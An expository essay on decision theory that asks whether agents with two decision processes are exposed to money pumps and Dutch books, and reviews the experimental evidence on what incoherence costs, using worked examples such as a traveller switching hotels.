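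The test can detect choices that no fixed mixture could produce. When Regenwetter and colleagues simulated data from 1,000 randomly chosen patterns of this kind, it rejected about 77 per cent of them. But a randomly chosen pattern may lie far from any mixture, and the test would more often miss someone who switched only slightly. Birnbaum (2011) points out in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that the analysis also assumes people draw a ranking at random for each choice. Someone who stayed in one frame of mind for a dozen choices would not fit that assumption.

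Researchers still disagree about whether Tversky's original pattern replicates. *Risky decision making* cites three later studies that failed to reproduce it, while Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, report that many individuals in six replications had non-transitive majorities of the predicted kind. As the adviser example shows, both sides could be right about the majorities without anyone having had a cyclic preference. Brain injury also seems able to make choices variable without making preferences cyclic. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* used the triangle inequality to study people with injuries to a region at the front of the brain.

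The clearest exception in the reanalysis was an experiment in which four of 12 birds significantly violated the triangle inequalities. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* suggests that this can happen when a single test mixes different motivations. A bird may have one sensible ranking when hungry and another when frightened, and if some pairs frighten it more than others, it is in Omar's position.

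For mixed-process agents, I would not read much comfort into the human results if they are taken as a general verdict.

The experimenters presented the pairs in random order and under constant conditions. This is the right way to test whether people's rankings are transitive, but it removes most of the things that might lead people to use a particular process for a particular pair, such as a queue, a deadline or a smell from the kitchen. The results suggest that people seldom cycle when their circumstances don't vary with the options, but they provide little evidence about other cases.

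### Planners, doers and cues

Economists have modelled divided agents mainly to explain why people struggle to save, diet or give up drugs. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) treat a person as an organisation with one planner and a series of doers, one for each period of life. Shefrin (2025) describes the version they published in 1981 as the first formal economic model with two systems. A doer's utility depends only on what the person consumes in that doer's period, and always rises with consumption. The planner's utility depends on how satisfied all the doers are.

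Suppose someone will earn £100 in each of three periods and can borrow without interest. The first doer, left alone, would borrow £200 and spend all £300 at once, leaving nothing for the other two periods. The planner would usually spread the money out. Each has a coherent aim, but the doer controls the spending.

The planner has two ways to influence a doer. It can make spending less enjoyable, for instance through guilt, but this also reduces the pleasure of what the person still buys. Or it can impose a rule that removes some of the doer's options, such as a ban on borrowing. Shefrin and Thaler compare this to a bank owner who would interview loan applicants personally but makes an employee go by a credit score, because the employee may be careless or dishonest. The rule discards useful information, which the owner accepts in order to control the employee's decisions.

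Some odd-looking choices make sense as parts of such a rule. Many students turn down subsidised loans at 3 per cent, although they could put the money in a savings account and profit. Christmas clubs, which hold people's savings until December, attracted customers for years while paying no interest. Someone who looked only at the returns would conclude that these people preferred less money to more.

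Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, instead treat some of the fast process's choices as mistakes. In their model of addiction, past use makes a person sensitive to cues in the environment, and a cue can then trigger drug use that is a mistake. The person knows this and takes steps to manage it. An addict who avoids a certain street but buys the drug after meeting a dealer by accident has not changed their mind about its value. This is like explaining Ana's hurried lunches as mistakes by someone who wants salad every day. On this account, the addict has one set of preferences, and some of their behaviour conflicts with it.

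*A Foundation for Cue-Triggered Behavior* instead gives the "hot" self preferences of its own. A cue such as a picture of a starving child arouses that self and increases its weight in the decision, which may lead the person to donate. If the weights never changed, the person would maximise a single blended utility function, and their choices could not cycle. The reversals arise because the weights change with the cue, and choices can cycle when different pairs of options come with different cues.

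### Conflict over meals, coherence over menus

A planner that restricts a doer's options is choosing among sets of options, and these choices can be coherent even when the person is torn about the options themselves. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, analyze this using the example of a diner who picks a restaurant, and therefore a menu, in the morning and a meal at lunchtime.

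The model has two utility functions. The first, u, measures how much the diner values a meal in the morning if it will be the only one available. The second, v, measures how tempting the meal is at lunchtime. The value of a menu M is

U(M) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y range over the meals on the menu. At lunchtime, the diner picks the meal with the highest u + v, which is a compromise between the two functions. The last term subtracts the temptation of the most tempting meal on offer. If the diner eats that meal, its v cancels out and the menu is worth the meal's u. If the diner resists it, what remains after the subtraction is u minus a cost of self-control.

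Let salad have u = 5 and v = 0, and let a burger have u = 2 and v = 2.

| Menu | Meal chosen | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Salad | (5 + 0) − 0 = 5 |
| Salad and burger | Salad | (5 + 0) − 2 = 3 |
| Burger only | Burger | (2 + 2) − 2 = 2 |

The diner eats the salad from the first two menus but prefers the first, because resisting the burger lowers the second menu's value by 2. If the burger's v were 4 instead, its u + v would be 6 and the diner would eat it whenever it was available. The menu with both meals would then be worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as the burger alone.

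An ordinary maximiser of expected utility never prefers a shorter menu, since it can ignore whatever it doesn't want. The diner does, yet breaks none of the usual axioms when they are applied to menus. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that an agent's preferences over menus fit their formula, for some u and v, if and only if they satisfy completeness and transitivity, continuity, independence, and a further axiom, set betweenness. Under set betweenness, if M is at least as good as N, then a menu that combines them is no better than M and no worse than N. In the table, the combined menu's value of 3 lies between the separate menus' values of 5 and 2.

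If temptations add up, a restaurant with both chips and cake may be worse for the diner than either one with only chips or one with only cake, but set betweenness rules this out. Independence also matters, because in a variant without it that Gul and Pesendorfer describe, the diner may choose only the salad from one menu and only the burger from another, although both menus include both meals.

The menu preferences don't reveal what happens at lunchtime, however. In Bénabou and Pycia, in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*,

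 the same values come from a contest between a planner and a doer. The planner's utility is u + v and the doer's is v. Each spends effort to get its way, and its chance of winning is its share of the total effort. The planner gains 5 − 4 = 1 if the diner eats salad instead of the burger, while the doer gains 2 − 0 = 2 if the diner eats the burger. In equilibrium the doer spends twice as much effort as the planner, so the diner eats the burger two times in three. Judged by u, the menu is worth 1/3 · 5 + 2/3 · 2 = 3, exactly as before.

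In the morning, then, a diner who will certainly resist but loses 2 units of utility by doing so has the same preferences as one who loses none by resisting but will probably give in. They differ only in what they choose at lunch. Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, find a related connection between costly self-control and random temptation.

Omar is a harder case than either version of Gul and Pesendorfer's diner. The diner always picks the meal with the highest u + v, so those choices never form a cycle, but Omar's choices between hotels do. He can still rank menus of hotels without a cycle. Suppose he knows about the £30 rule and, when he deliberates, judges each pair by the hotel he will end up choosing. He will choose C, his considered favourite, from A and C; A from A and B; and B, the one above the nightclub, from B and C. So he ranks the pairs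 in that order, and if the website lets him filter out B before he starts looking, he has a good reason to do it. If he didn't know about his weakness for photographs, he would expect to pick C from B and C, and would leave the filter off.

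## Money pumps and Dutch books tested on a mixed agent

Suppose that Omar, who chooses hotels by their photographs unless two prices differ by more than £30, has booked hotel C, next to the station. The website lets him change hotels for a £1 fee, and every change that appeals to him seems worth at least that. It offers him B and then A, and he switches both times because of the photographs. When it offers him C, he stops to think and decides that switching back is worth another £1. The differences in room price cancel out over the three changes, so he ends up with his original room and £3 less.

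Money-pump arguments conclude from losses of this kind that an agent's preferences are irrational. Spelled out, the reasoning has five premises:

1. The agent has the offending preferences at the time of each trade.
2. It acts on them.
3. It neither foresees the series of trades nor remembers it, or else foresight and memory don't help.
4. The loss counts as a loss by the agent's own lights.
5. Preferences that would lead to a sure loss in some possible situation are irrational.

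Dutch book arguments have the same structure, but use credences instead of preferences and bets instead of trades. For an agent with one decision process, the dispute is mostly about foresight and the last premise, but all five premises need re-examining when the agent has two processes.

### What Omar prefers, and what he could have done

Someone who sells a piano, misses it, and buys it back for more than they got has lost money but isn't necessarily irrational. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* excludes such cases by holding the agent's preferences fixed from the first offer to the last. If Omar's preferences are those of whichever process is in control, they aren't fixed. He ranks the options A, B, C when he looks at the photographs and C, A, B when he thinks, and neither ranking contains a cycle. On this reading the first premise is false, and Omar, like the piano seller, can lose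 money without being irrational.

Unlike the piano seller, who learned something between the two sales, Omar learned nothing, and the website can take him through the same cycle again tomorrow. If we follow Bales in treating preferences as dispositions to choose, Omar has cyclic preferences throughout, because even before any offer arrives he is disposed to choose B over C, A over B, and C over A. He might object that a hotel picked by its photograph is a different outcome from the same hotel picked after some thought. Under Gustafsson's rule, two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Once Omar is in the room, he seems to have little reason to care how he picked it.

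The second premise relies on an unstated assumption about what the agent can do. Gustafsson's central principle is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. "Could have" here means that a plan for keeping it was available, which requires that the agent can follow the plan intentionally. Gustafsson stipulates that every plan in his examples is available. For Omar, the plan of refusing every change is available only if he can resist the photographs. If he can but doesn't bother, he is irrational under the principle. If he has clicked before any intention could stop him, he couldn't have followed the plan and the principle doesn't apply, though he has lost the same £3.

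Suppose his deliberate process now vetoes a trade once it notices a circuit, and he starts with A. The site offers C, and after some thought he takes it. It then offers B, and he takes that because of the photographs. When it offers A, he realises that he had A an hour ago and refuses. He is left with B, the room above the nightclub, and is £2 poorer. Both of his processes rank A above B, so he would have done better by either ranking to pay the third pound. The veto would have been useful one step earlier, when the site offered him B for C, but there was no circuit to notice then.

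A fast process that starts afresh with each offer never detects that the trades form a cycle. This would not matter if it acted alone, because the photographs lead Omar from C to B to A, where he stops. Only deliberation takes him from A back to C. His loss comes from switching between the two processes, and it can be repeated because the fast process responds to the tenth cycle exactly as it did to the first.

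### Agents that look ahead

The third premise, about foresight and memory, has drawn the most attention. A myopic agent assesses each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will choose later and works backwards from there. A sophisticated agent with one process might have cyclic preferences, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose it holds A and knows that a trader will offer it C, then B, then A again, each for a small fee. It predicts that it would accept the last trade, so accepting B would mean ending up with A and paying for it. It prefers C to that, so it takes C and stops, having paid one fee for something it prefers to A.

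Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, propose a money pump that also exploits an agent that uses foresight. An earlier pump relied on the strong assumption that the agent would keep trusting its own rationality even after making an irrational choice. Theirs avoids this assumption by using a series of offers that ends as soon as the agent makes the choice that foresight recommends.

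Gustafsson's book gives one such pump, the Upfront Money Pump. The agent holds A and gets up to three offers, in this order: pay a fee to keep A, swap A for B, and swap A for C. Accepting any offer ends the series. The agent would take C at the third offer, so the second is in effect a choice between B and C, and it would take B. The first is then a choice between B and A less the fee. If the fee is small, the agent prefers the latter, so it pays to keep A when it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

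This pump fails against Omar. When the site offers him B for A, his fast process compares the two photographs and stays with A, whatever comes next. If he deliberated about that offer, he would see that refusing leads to C, his considered favourite, and would also refuse. Either way he reaches the third offer and takes C, so he has no reason to pay at the start. The pump works only on a chooser who looks ahead and prefers B to C. Omar's fast process has that preference but doesn't look ahead, and when he deliberates he prefers C.

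The crude pump can still take him from C to B to A and back to C, because deliberation doesn't affect his choices until the third offer, and by then paying £1 for C is sensible. If he starts with A, he can foresee that taking C would lead to B and then back to A, with a fee each time. So he avoids the pump by refusing C, even though he thinks it is the best hotel.

### Plans and successive selves

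Foresight can also make an agent give up money for certain. Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, shows this with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Suppose that someone who dislikes unknown odds values a £100 prize on red at £33.33, but the same prize on black, or on yellow, at only £20. Before a coin toss, they choose between two offers:

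- A single ticket pays £1 for certain, plus £100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or tails and the ball is yellow. The coin makes the chance of the prize exactly one in three whatever the urn contains, so the ticket is worth £34.33.
- A later choice lets them see the coin first. After heads, they can have £100 on red, or £2 plus £100 on black. After tails, they can have £100 on red, or £2 plus £100 on yellow.

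A chooser who takes the later option, then bets on black after heads and yellow after tails, gets exactly £1 more than the single ticket pays, whatever happens. But a sophisticated chooser foresees that after heads they will value the black bet at £22 and the red one at £33.33, so they will take red. The same goes for tails. The later option is therefore worth only £33.33 to them, so they buy the single ticket.

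A resolute agent would avoid this by choosing the better plan at the start and keeping to it, even when it would later prefer to do something else. The philosopher Edward McClennen, whom Jaffray follows, described resolute choice as "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". Jaffray works out how much cooperation this takes. To stop money pumps, each self need only promise to make decisions that belong to some undominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another does at least as well whatever happens and sometimes does better, and an undominated strategy never includes paying to return to an earlier position. This promise does not guarantee a good overall result, because the selves may take their steps from different undominated strategies, and those steps may combine badly. Under Jaffray's stronger scheme, each self chooses by its own standard,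 but only among strategies that are undominated as wholes.

Jaffray argues that the selves have reason to cooperate because they share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another. That is plausible when each self can think. But in Omar's case the parties are processes, and his response to photographs can't take part in an agreement because it doesn't represent the plan. Omar can control the fast process by logging out, asking a friend to deal with the site, or practising saying no until refusal becomes the habit, much as Shefrin and Thaler's planner controls a doer by banning it from borrowing. He also has to know that he needs these measures, and he may deliberate without knowing what his habits will do.

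### Losses and defects

The photographs don't show the fee, so Omar's fast process can't count it as a loss, but his deliberate process does. That is enough to show a loss when the trades bring him back to where he began, because he then has the same room and less money, which is worse in one respect he cares about and better in none. If the trades stop earlier, his two rankings may differ on whether he has lost. For example, if he starts with C and stops at A after paying £2, he has traded up according to the photographs but down according to his considered judgement.

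Gustafsson is strict about what counts as exploitation, even for agents with one process. In his Three-Way Money Pump, an agent with cyclic preferences first picks A, B or C, and whichever it picks, it then pays for something it could have had for free. He does not count this as exploitation, because an agent that began with A may end up with a slightly worse version of C, which it may well prefer to A, so it has not paid for something it could have kept.

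Gustafsson bases the last premise on the idea that there is no rational luck, so whether your preferences are rational can't depend on whom you happen to meet. But this principle is about combinations of preferences. If it also applied to ways of making decisions, it would imply that almost every fast process is irrational, because a process that ignores some feature of its situation will lose money wherever somebody attaches a charge to that feature. Someone who signs for parcels without reading the form would lose £1 each time if couriers put a charge in the small print. The mere possibility of a sure loss is therefore much weaker evidence against a process than against a set of preferences.

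### Gaps, and the dispute over completeness

A more cautious description is that Omar prefers one hotel to another only when both processes rank it higher. He then prefers A to B, but has no preference between A and C or between B and C. This removes the cycle but violates completeness. Elliott Thornley calls this lack of preference a preferential gap in *There are no coherence theorems*. As with Ana's lunches, it differs from indifference because taking £1 off the price of A won't bring Omar's processes into agreement. In Thornley's example, a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg might not settle the choice.

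Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with gaps in their preferences, and Gustafsson develops it. The agent trades one thing for another that it can't compare with the first, then trades that for a slightly worse version of the first. Omar's trades before his late veto fit this pattern. He swapped hotel A for C and then C for B, which both processes rank below A.

The agent's preferences permit both swaps but don't require them, so it might escape by luck. To build a pump that always works, Gustafsson appeals to Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rational status of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. The second swap is then permissible, since the first item is no longer on offer. But the two swaps together are irrational, and he argues that a series of choices can't be irrational unless one of the choices is, so the first swap must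 be the mistake. This gives him a precautionary rule that an agent should keep an item if the alternative is a later choice between a slightly worse version of that item and something the agent can't compare with the original. He then describes offers in which an agent with gaps in its preferences has to lose if it follows the rule.

Thornley denies that only the future matters. An agent can adopt the policy of never choosing an option that it thinks worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, Omar would refuse B and keep C. Thornley proves that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it reasons backwards from them. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. At least one of them isn't worse than X, because otherwise the agent would have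 foreseen this and kept X. If Y is worse than X, the policy requires the agent to take Z. That would go against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, which contradicts the fact that at least one of the two options isn't.

Thornley writes about what advanced artificial agents will do, so he needs only to doubt that they will ignore their past choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* and think that the policy casts doubt on Separability as a rule of rationality. Another post makes a similar complaint in its title, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*. In a mixed-process agent, Separability fairly describes the fast process, which responds only to the current offer, but that is no sign that the process is rational. Thornley's policy needs a process that remembers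 past choices, but Omar's arbitration rule doesn't consult his deliberate process about B and C.

Readers of Thornley's essay raised several objections in the comments:

- To an outside observer, an agent that follows the policy will look more and more as if its preferences were complete, because each refusal commits it to something. Thornley answered that taking A over B commits it only to refusing anything worse than B. Its other gaps may stay open for a long time, or for good.
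- An agent might turn down X for a gamble, lose, and then get an offer slightly worse than X but much better than what it has left. The policy forbids this sensible trade. Thornley amended it to apply only if no uncertainty has been settled since the refusal.
- Suppose that an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. It may pick C, pay to move to B, and pay again to move to A. An agent that saw this coming would take A at once. But Thornley said he had become less sure that artificial agents will know what offers are coming.
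- Remembering refusals takes up memory that the agent might put to better use.

Omar's fast process never has information about later choices, so the concession about foresight matters for him. A further objection in the comments was that Gustafsson's precautionary rule would require someone who can't compare apples with bananas to take a banana now rather than choose later between an apple and a slightly worse banana, merely because they might pick the worse banana, even though they could pick the apple.

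In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell claim, against Thornley, that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy. Wentworth had published the opposite view four years earlier, suggesting that an agent with incomplete preferences should trade only for something it strictly prefers to what it holds. This rule blocks Chang's money pump, but Thornley points out that it also loses sure gains. An agent that could swap A for B, and then B for an improved A, will refuse the first swap because it doesn't strictly prefer B to A, so it never gets the improvement.

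*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) distinguishes unexploitable agents from opportunistic ones. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it. Petersen allows an agent's preferences to be incomplete, but not to contain a cycle that includes a strict preference. Without uncertainty, even a myopic agent with such preferences is unexploitable. To be opportunistic as well, it has to look ahead and choose, from the plans it finds acceptable, one that was not worse than any of the others at any earlier stage. Petersen proves that this rule works for agents that reason backwards, with or without uncertainty.

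Omar satisfies the condition if his preferences are those that both his processes share. If he changed hotels only when both processes agreed, nobody could lead him through a series of swaps back to the hotel he started with, though he would miss some good swaps. He loses money because his arbitration rule lets one process decide each change alone.

Petersen also asks whether such an agent will end up behaving as if it had no gaps, a narrowing called trammelling. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards either, but once it is walking we can predict where it will stop. One commenter replied that this "frontloads all the trammelling", because the gap closes when the agent picks its plan. Both descriptions seem right, since the agent is free when it picks its plan but not afterwards.

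This dispute matters because Gustafsson assumes completeness in his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, though not in his argument against cycles. Bales suspects that the completeness pump succeeds for the purpose of modelling behaviour, but he doesn't develop the argument.

Violating continuity does not by itself expose an agent to a true money pump, even if we grant completeness. Suppose that an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would settle for B rather than run any risk of C, however small, to get A. If it also prefers A minus a penny to B, then it prefers A minus a penny to any gamble between A and C. The agent will therefore pay a penny to escape a 10 per cent risk of C, and the same to escape a risk of 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. Someone selling insurance could profit from this, but Bales calls it quasi-exploitation because each payment removes a risk and no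 loss is certain. A fast process could easily produce this pattern if the thought of a disaster causes the same alarm whatever its probability.

### Two credences for one ticket

A bettor's fast process has credence 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in no rain, while the deliberate process has credences of 0.4 and 0.6. Each pair obeys the laws of probability. A bookmaker who hurries the bettor can charge 70p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. With time to deliberate, the bettor will sell the ticket back for 40p, losing 30p whether or not it rains. The loss on a £1 ticket is the difference between the two credences, in pounds. The bookmaker can collect it only by choosing which process is used for each trade, or by waiting for the right one.

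The bookmaker could do the same to two people. If Priya buys the ticket for 70p and Ben sells one for 40p, the bookmaker makes a certain 30p, but neither is irrational for disagreeing about the weather. So the sure loss doesn't by itself show that the bettor is inconsistent. Nor does the fact that the bettor's bets are all made with the same money, since a married couple can share their money and still disagree.

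Some philosophers think a Dutch book exposes a fault in the agent even if nobody ever places a bet. Brian Skyrms, building on Frank Ramsey, treated it as a way of dramatising an inconsistency in how the agent evaluates things. For example, an agent with credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain would price a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and another that pays £1 if it doesn't at £1.20 in total. But it would value the same tickets at £1 when it considers them as a pair, because exactly one of them is certain to pay.

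Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, agrees that the loss is only a symptom, but objects to locating the fault in the agent's preferences. That would require defining credences by the bets an agent prefers, but credences have many other effects. Low confidence can spoil an athlete's performance, and growing confidence that a stranger is in the house produces fear. Christensen's own argument concerns a "simple agent", who values only money and values every pound equally. This agent's credences justify treating certain odds as fair. If those odds together allow bets that guarantee a loss, something is wrong with the odds, and therefore with the credences that justified them.

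The agent has to be simple so that one bet can't change the value of another, the way having one roast duck makes a second less attractive. Christensen thinks the betting only reveals a fault in the beliefs, and that agents with richer values, or with no preferences at all, can have the same fault. He concedes that the argument draws on a general intuition that beliefs should fit together.

Skyrms and Christensen both require the conflicting evaluations to belong to one evaluator. Christensen quotes the philosopher Mark Kaplan's remark that "You have only one state of opinion to adopt", but the question here is whether the mixed bettor has only one.

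Christensen's broad view of belief suggests a way to tell whether two processes that disagree amount to one inconsistent evaluator. If the hurried 0.7 also makes the bettor pack an umbrella, worry about the picnic and expect wet roads, it is an opinion about the weather, and it conflicts with another that the bettor holds. If it leads to nothing except a number given to a bookmaker, it is more like misreading a gauge. It also matters whether both answers persist. A bettor who says 0.7, thinks, and settles on 0.4 has changed their mind, which is not inconsistent. But a bettor who goes back to 0.7 whenever somebody hurries them, having learned nothing about the weather, has not changed their mind in the same way. The two processes therefore amount to one inconsistent evaluator when both answers persist and both guide the rest of what the agent thinks and does. Otherwise, the bookmaker can exploit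 the agent without showing that it is inconsistent.

### Which way to repair

Even an agent that is inconsistent in this full sense may have no reason, by its own standards, to change. Katja Grace raises this puzzle about someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. After three swaps, one of which costs a penny, this person has the original slice again and a penny less. The person regarded each swap as an improvement, so it is unclear why the lost penny, as a reason to change, should count for more than those improvements.

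Inconsistent prices make the puzzle worse. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, can go from $2 to an apple to $1 without making a trade they object to. They are then implicitly indifferent between $1 and $2 and, if they repeat the trades, between any two sums of money and anything that money can buy, much as everything follows from a contradiction in logic. They can then justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent. Grace notes that slightly incoherent people don't seem to be indifferent between everything, and that people seem to grow more coherent with time. She wants an explanation that would also hold for minds unlike ours.

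Having two processes limits an agent's losses. If a shopper's fast process prices an apple at $2 and the deliberate one at $1, the price drops from $2 to $1 only when the shopper switches processes, and on reflection the shopper can decide that $2 was too much. But the shopper could instead decide that the fast price was right and the deliberate one too low.

Omar has the same difficulty. He can remove his cycle by reversing any one of his three choices. Reversing the choice between A and C gives the ranking A, B, C, which the photographs suggest. Reversing the choice between B and C gives C, A, B, his considered ranking. Reversing the choice between A and B gives B, C, A, which he has no reason to adopt, because both of his processes rank A above B. He can therefore rule out one repair, which is more guidance than the pizza eater has. But either of the other two would save him the £3, and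 the axioms give him no reason to trust his judgement over the photographs.

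## Evidence on whether incoherence is costly

Omar lost his £3 because a website made him three offers in exactly the right order. Researchers have done surprisingly few of the experiments and surveys needed to find out how often real people lose anything through incoherence.

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, looked for evidence that incoherence is costly. They searched a database of academic articles for "money pump" and "Dutch book", each combined with words for transitivity and intransitivity, and found 107 articles. None described a person who kept losing money because of intransitive choices among three or more options. Searches on other coherence norms found little more evidence of costs. For example, none of 200 publications on the norm that the polite guest breaks demonstrated a cost.

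They also asked the roughly 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. Respondents named ten studies, only one of which seemed to deserve a closer look.

Arkes and colleagues add that a lack of evidence of costs does not show that there are none. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, or they may have looked for them, found none and been unable to publish the result. The search also relied mostly on titles and abstracts, so it could have missed costs that an article mentions only in passing.

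### Pumping people in the laboratory

The best evidence comes from preference reversals, in which a person chooses one bet but puts a higher price on another. In one commonly used pair, the safer bet gives a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The long shot gives an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Each is worth about $3.85 on average. Many people would rather play the safer bet but ask a higher price for the long shot.

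Preference reversal persists when people play for real money. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reports that the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic found it among gamblers staking their own money in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists Grether and Plott set out to discredit the finding. When their participants chose the safer of two bets, they put a higher price on the other bet 56 per cent of the time if they received a flat fee, and 70 per cent of the time if they played for real money.

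Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds, whereas people choosing between bets give the odds more weight. If so, someone who chooses one bet but puts a higher price on the other has two procedures for ranking bets, and the form of the question determines which one they use.

A trader can easily take money from someone who prefers bet A to bet B but prices A at $3 and B at $5. The trader sells them B for $5, swaps it for A, and buys A back for $3, which leaves them with no bet and $2 less.

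Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles on reversals and related violations, of which only four tested whether people who reversed then lost money. In all four, the experimenters used trades of this kind against them:

- Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) found that the trades cut the average cost of each reversal by 39 per cent. They didn't make reversals any less frequent, though these were already uncommon.
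- Chu and Chu (1990) counted 39 reversals before the trades and 5 after at most two of them. In a group with no limit on the number of trades, reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three.
- Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, started with a reversal rate of 33 per cent. It halved after three rounds and was below 5 per cent after the ninth.
- Cherry and Shogren (2007) found that only 2 of their 54 participants still reversed after three rounds.

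Arkes and his co-authors stress how quickly people learned. But the participants in these experiments generally learned by losing money, so incoherence did cost them while someone was there to exploit it.

What they learned is less clear. Cherry and colleagues report that people stopped reversing by lowering the prices they put on risky bets, while still preferring the same bets. The effect carried over to hypothetical choices, including lotteries over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. Cherry and Shogren got similar effects by explaining money pumps with made-up examples, without taking anyone's money, and their participants also put lower values on long shots in other tasks. Perhaps these people had worked out what a long shot was worth to them, or perhaps they had learned that quoting a high price for one loses money, but either lesson would protect them from the trader.

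The 1985 result is easier to interpret because a reversal costs the difference between the two prices. People who bring their prices closer together therefore lose less, even if they reverse their preferences just as often.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, doubt that these experiments show much about ordinary markets, because few people outside confidence tricks suffer an obvious loss within minutes of an inconsistent answer. People probably avoid confidence tricks more by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door, than by having consistent preferences. In their own experiment, participants traded repeatedly in markets where nobody set out to exploit their inconsistencies. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank with repetition, but preference reversals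 did not decline.

Other researchers have seen reversals decline in repeated auctions. Loomes and colleagues suggest that this may happen because sellers copy the market price. In the auctions concerned, the market price is lower than most sellers ask, so sellers who move towards it ask for less. The asking price of a long shot has further to fall, so it can drop below that of the safer bet even if no seller has noticed a mistake.

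Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, found fewer preference reversals when people valued bets by stating a probability instead of a sum of money. A fall in reversals therefore needn't mean that people have become more coherent, since changing the form of the question can also reduce them.

### Bad bets and bad forecasts

A money pump needs a trader, but an incoherent bet can be a bad one even without someone to exploit it. Suppose one ticket pays £10 if it rains tomorrow, and another at the same price pays £10 if it rains and thunders. Anyone who buys the second instead of the first gives up the chance of winning on a day with rain but no thunder, and gets nothing in return. The purchase violates the conjunction rule, under which two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all.

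Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found that people made such bets when the payoffs were real, and Bonini, Tentori and Osherson (2004) found the same with hypothetical money. Arkes and colleagues concede that these studies come as close as any to showing that incoherence is costly, but object that neither tested whether the mistake would persist under arbitrage. That objection seems irrelevant to the first bet, because the buyer has already accepted a worse chance of winning, even if they learn quickly afterwards.

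Incoherence also makes forecasts less accurate, at least on one common measure. Researchers sometimes repair incoherent forecasts by replacing them with the nearest coherent set, the one that minimises the sum of squared changes. This method is called the coherent approximation principle, and *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* applies it to panels of judges.

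It also works for one person. Take the agent with credence 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. The nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4. We can score each pair by its squared error, counting whatever happens as 1 and whatever doesn't as 0:

| | Error before repair | Error after repair |
|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 |
| It doesn't rain | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

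The repair reduces the error by 0.02 whether or not it rains. Moving to the nearest coherent set always reduces the squared error by at least the sum of the squared changes, here 0.1² + 0.1². So incoherence makes the agent less accurate even if it never bets. But the loss of accuracy is small in this case, and most of the error remains after the repair because it comes from not knowing whether it will rain.

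A mixed-process agent may have two coherent forecasts that conflict. If the bettor's fast process has credence 0.7 in rain and the deliberate process has 0.4, the same method gives the average, 0.55. Always using 0.55 has a lower expected squared error than choosing between the two forecasts by coin toss, again whether or not it rains. It isn't necessarily better than always using the more accurate process, but the method doesn't identify which process is more accurate.

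*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) describes a version of the principle that can give some judges more influence than others, by minimising a weighted average of the distances from the judges' forecasts. Coherence weighting gives more weight to judges whose own forecasts fit together better, and in some forecasting studies it has outperformed a plain average. But the guarantee in the rain example doesn't extend to these weights, which help only if the more coherent judges also tend to be better informed.

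### Comparing coherent people with incoherent ones

Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, looked for such a tendency among academics. At the American Economic Association's annual meeting, they interviewed 133 men, nearly all economists, about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. The interviewer told each man that, among men in their fifties without symptoms, 5 per cent test positive and 2.5 per cent have the cancer. The interviewer then asked him to estimate the chance of cancer given a positive test, and the chance of a positive test given cancer.

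The laws of probability don't settle either answer, but they do settle the ratio. The share of men who have cancer and test positive is

P(cancer | positive) × 5% = P(positive | cancer) × 2.5%

so the first estimate must be half the second. Answers of 34 and 68 per cent, which are the published figures, pass this test. So do 5 and 10 per cent, which are far too low. To measure accuracy, the researchers asked separate questions about a man's lifetime risk of getting a diagnosis of prostate cancer and of dying from the disease.

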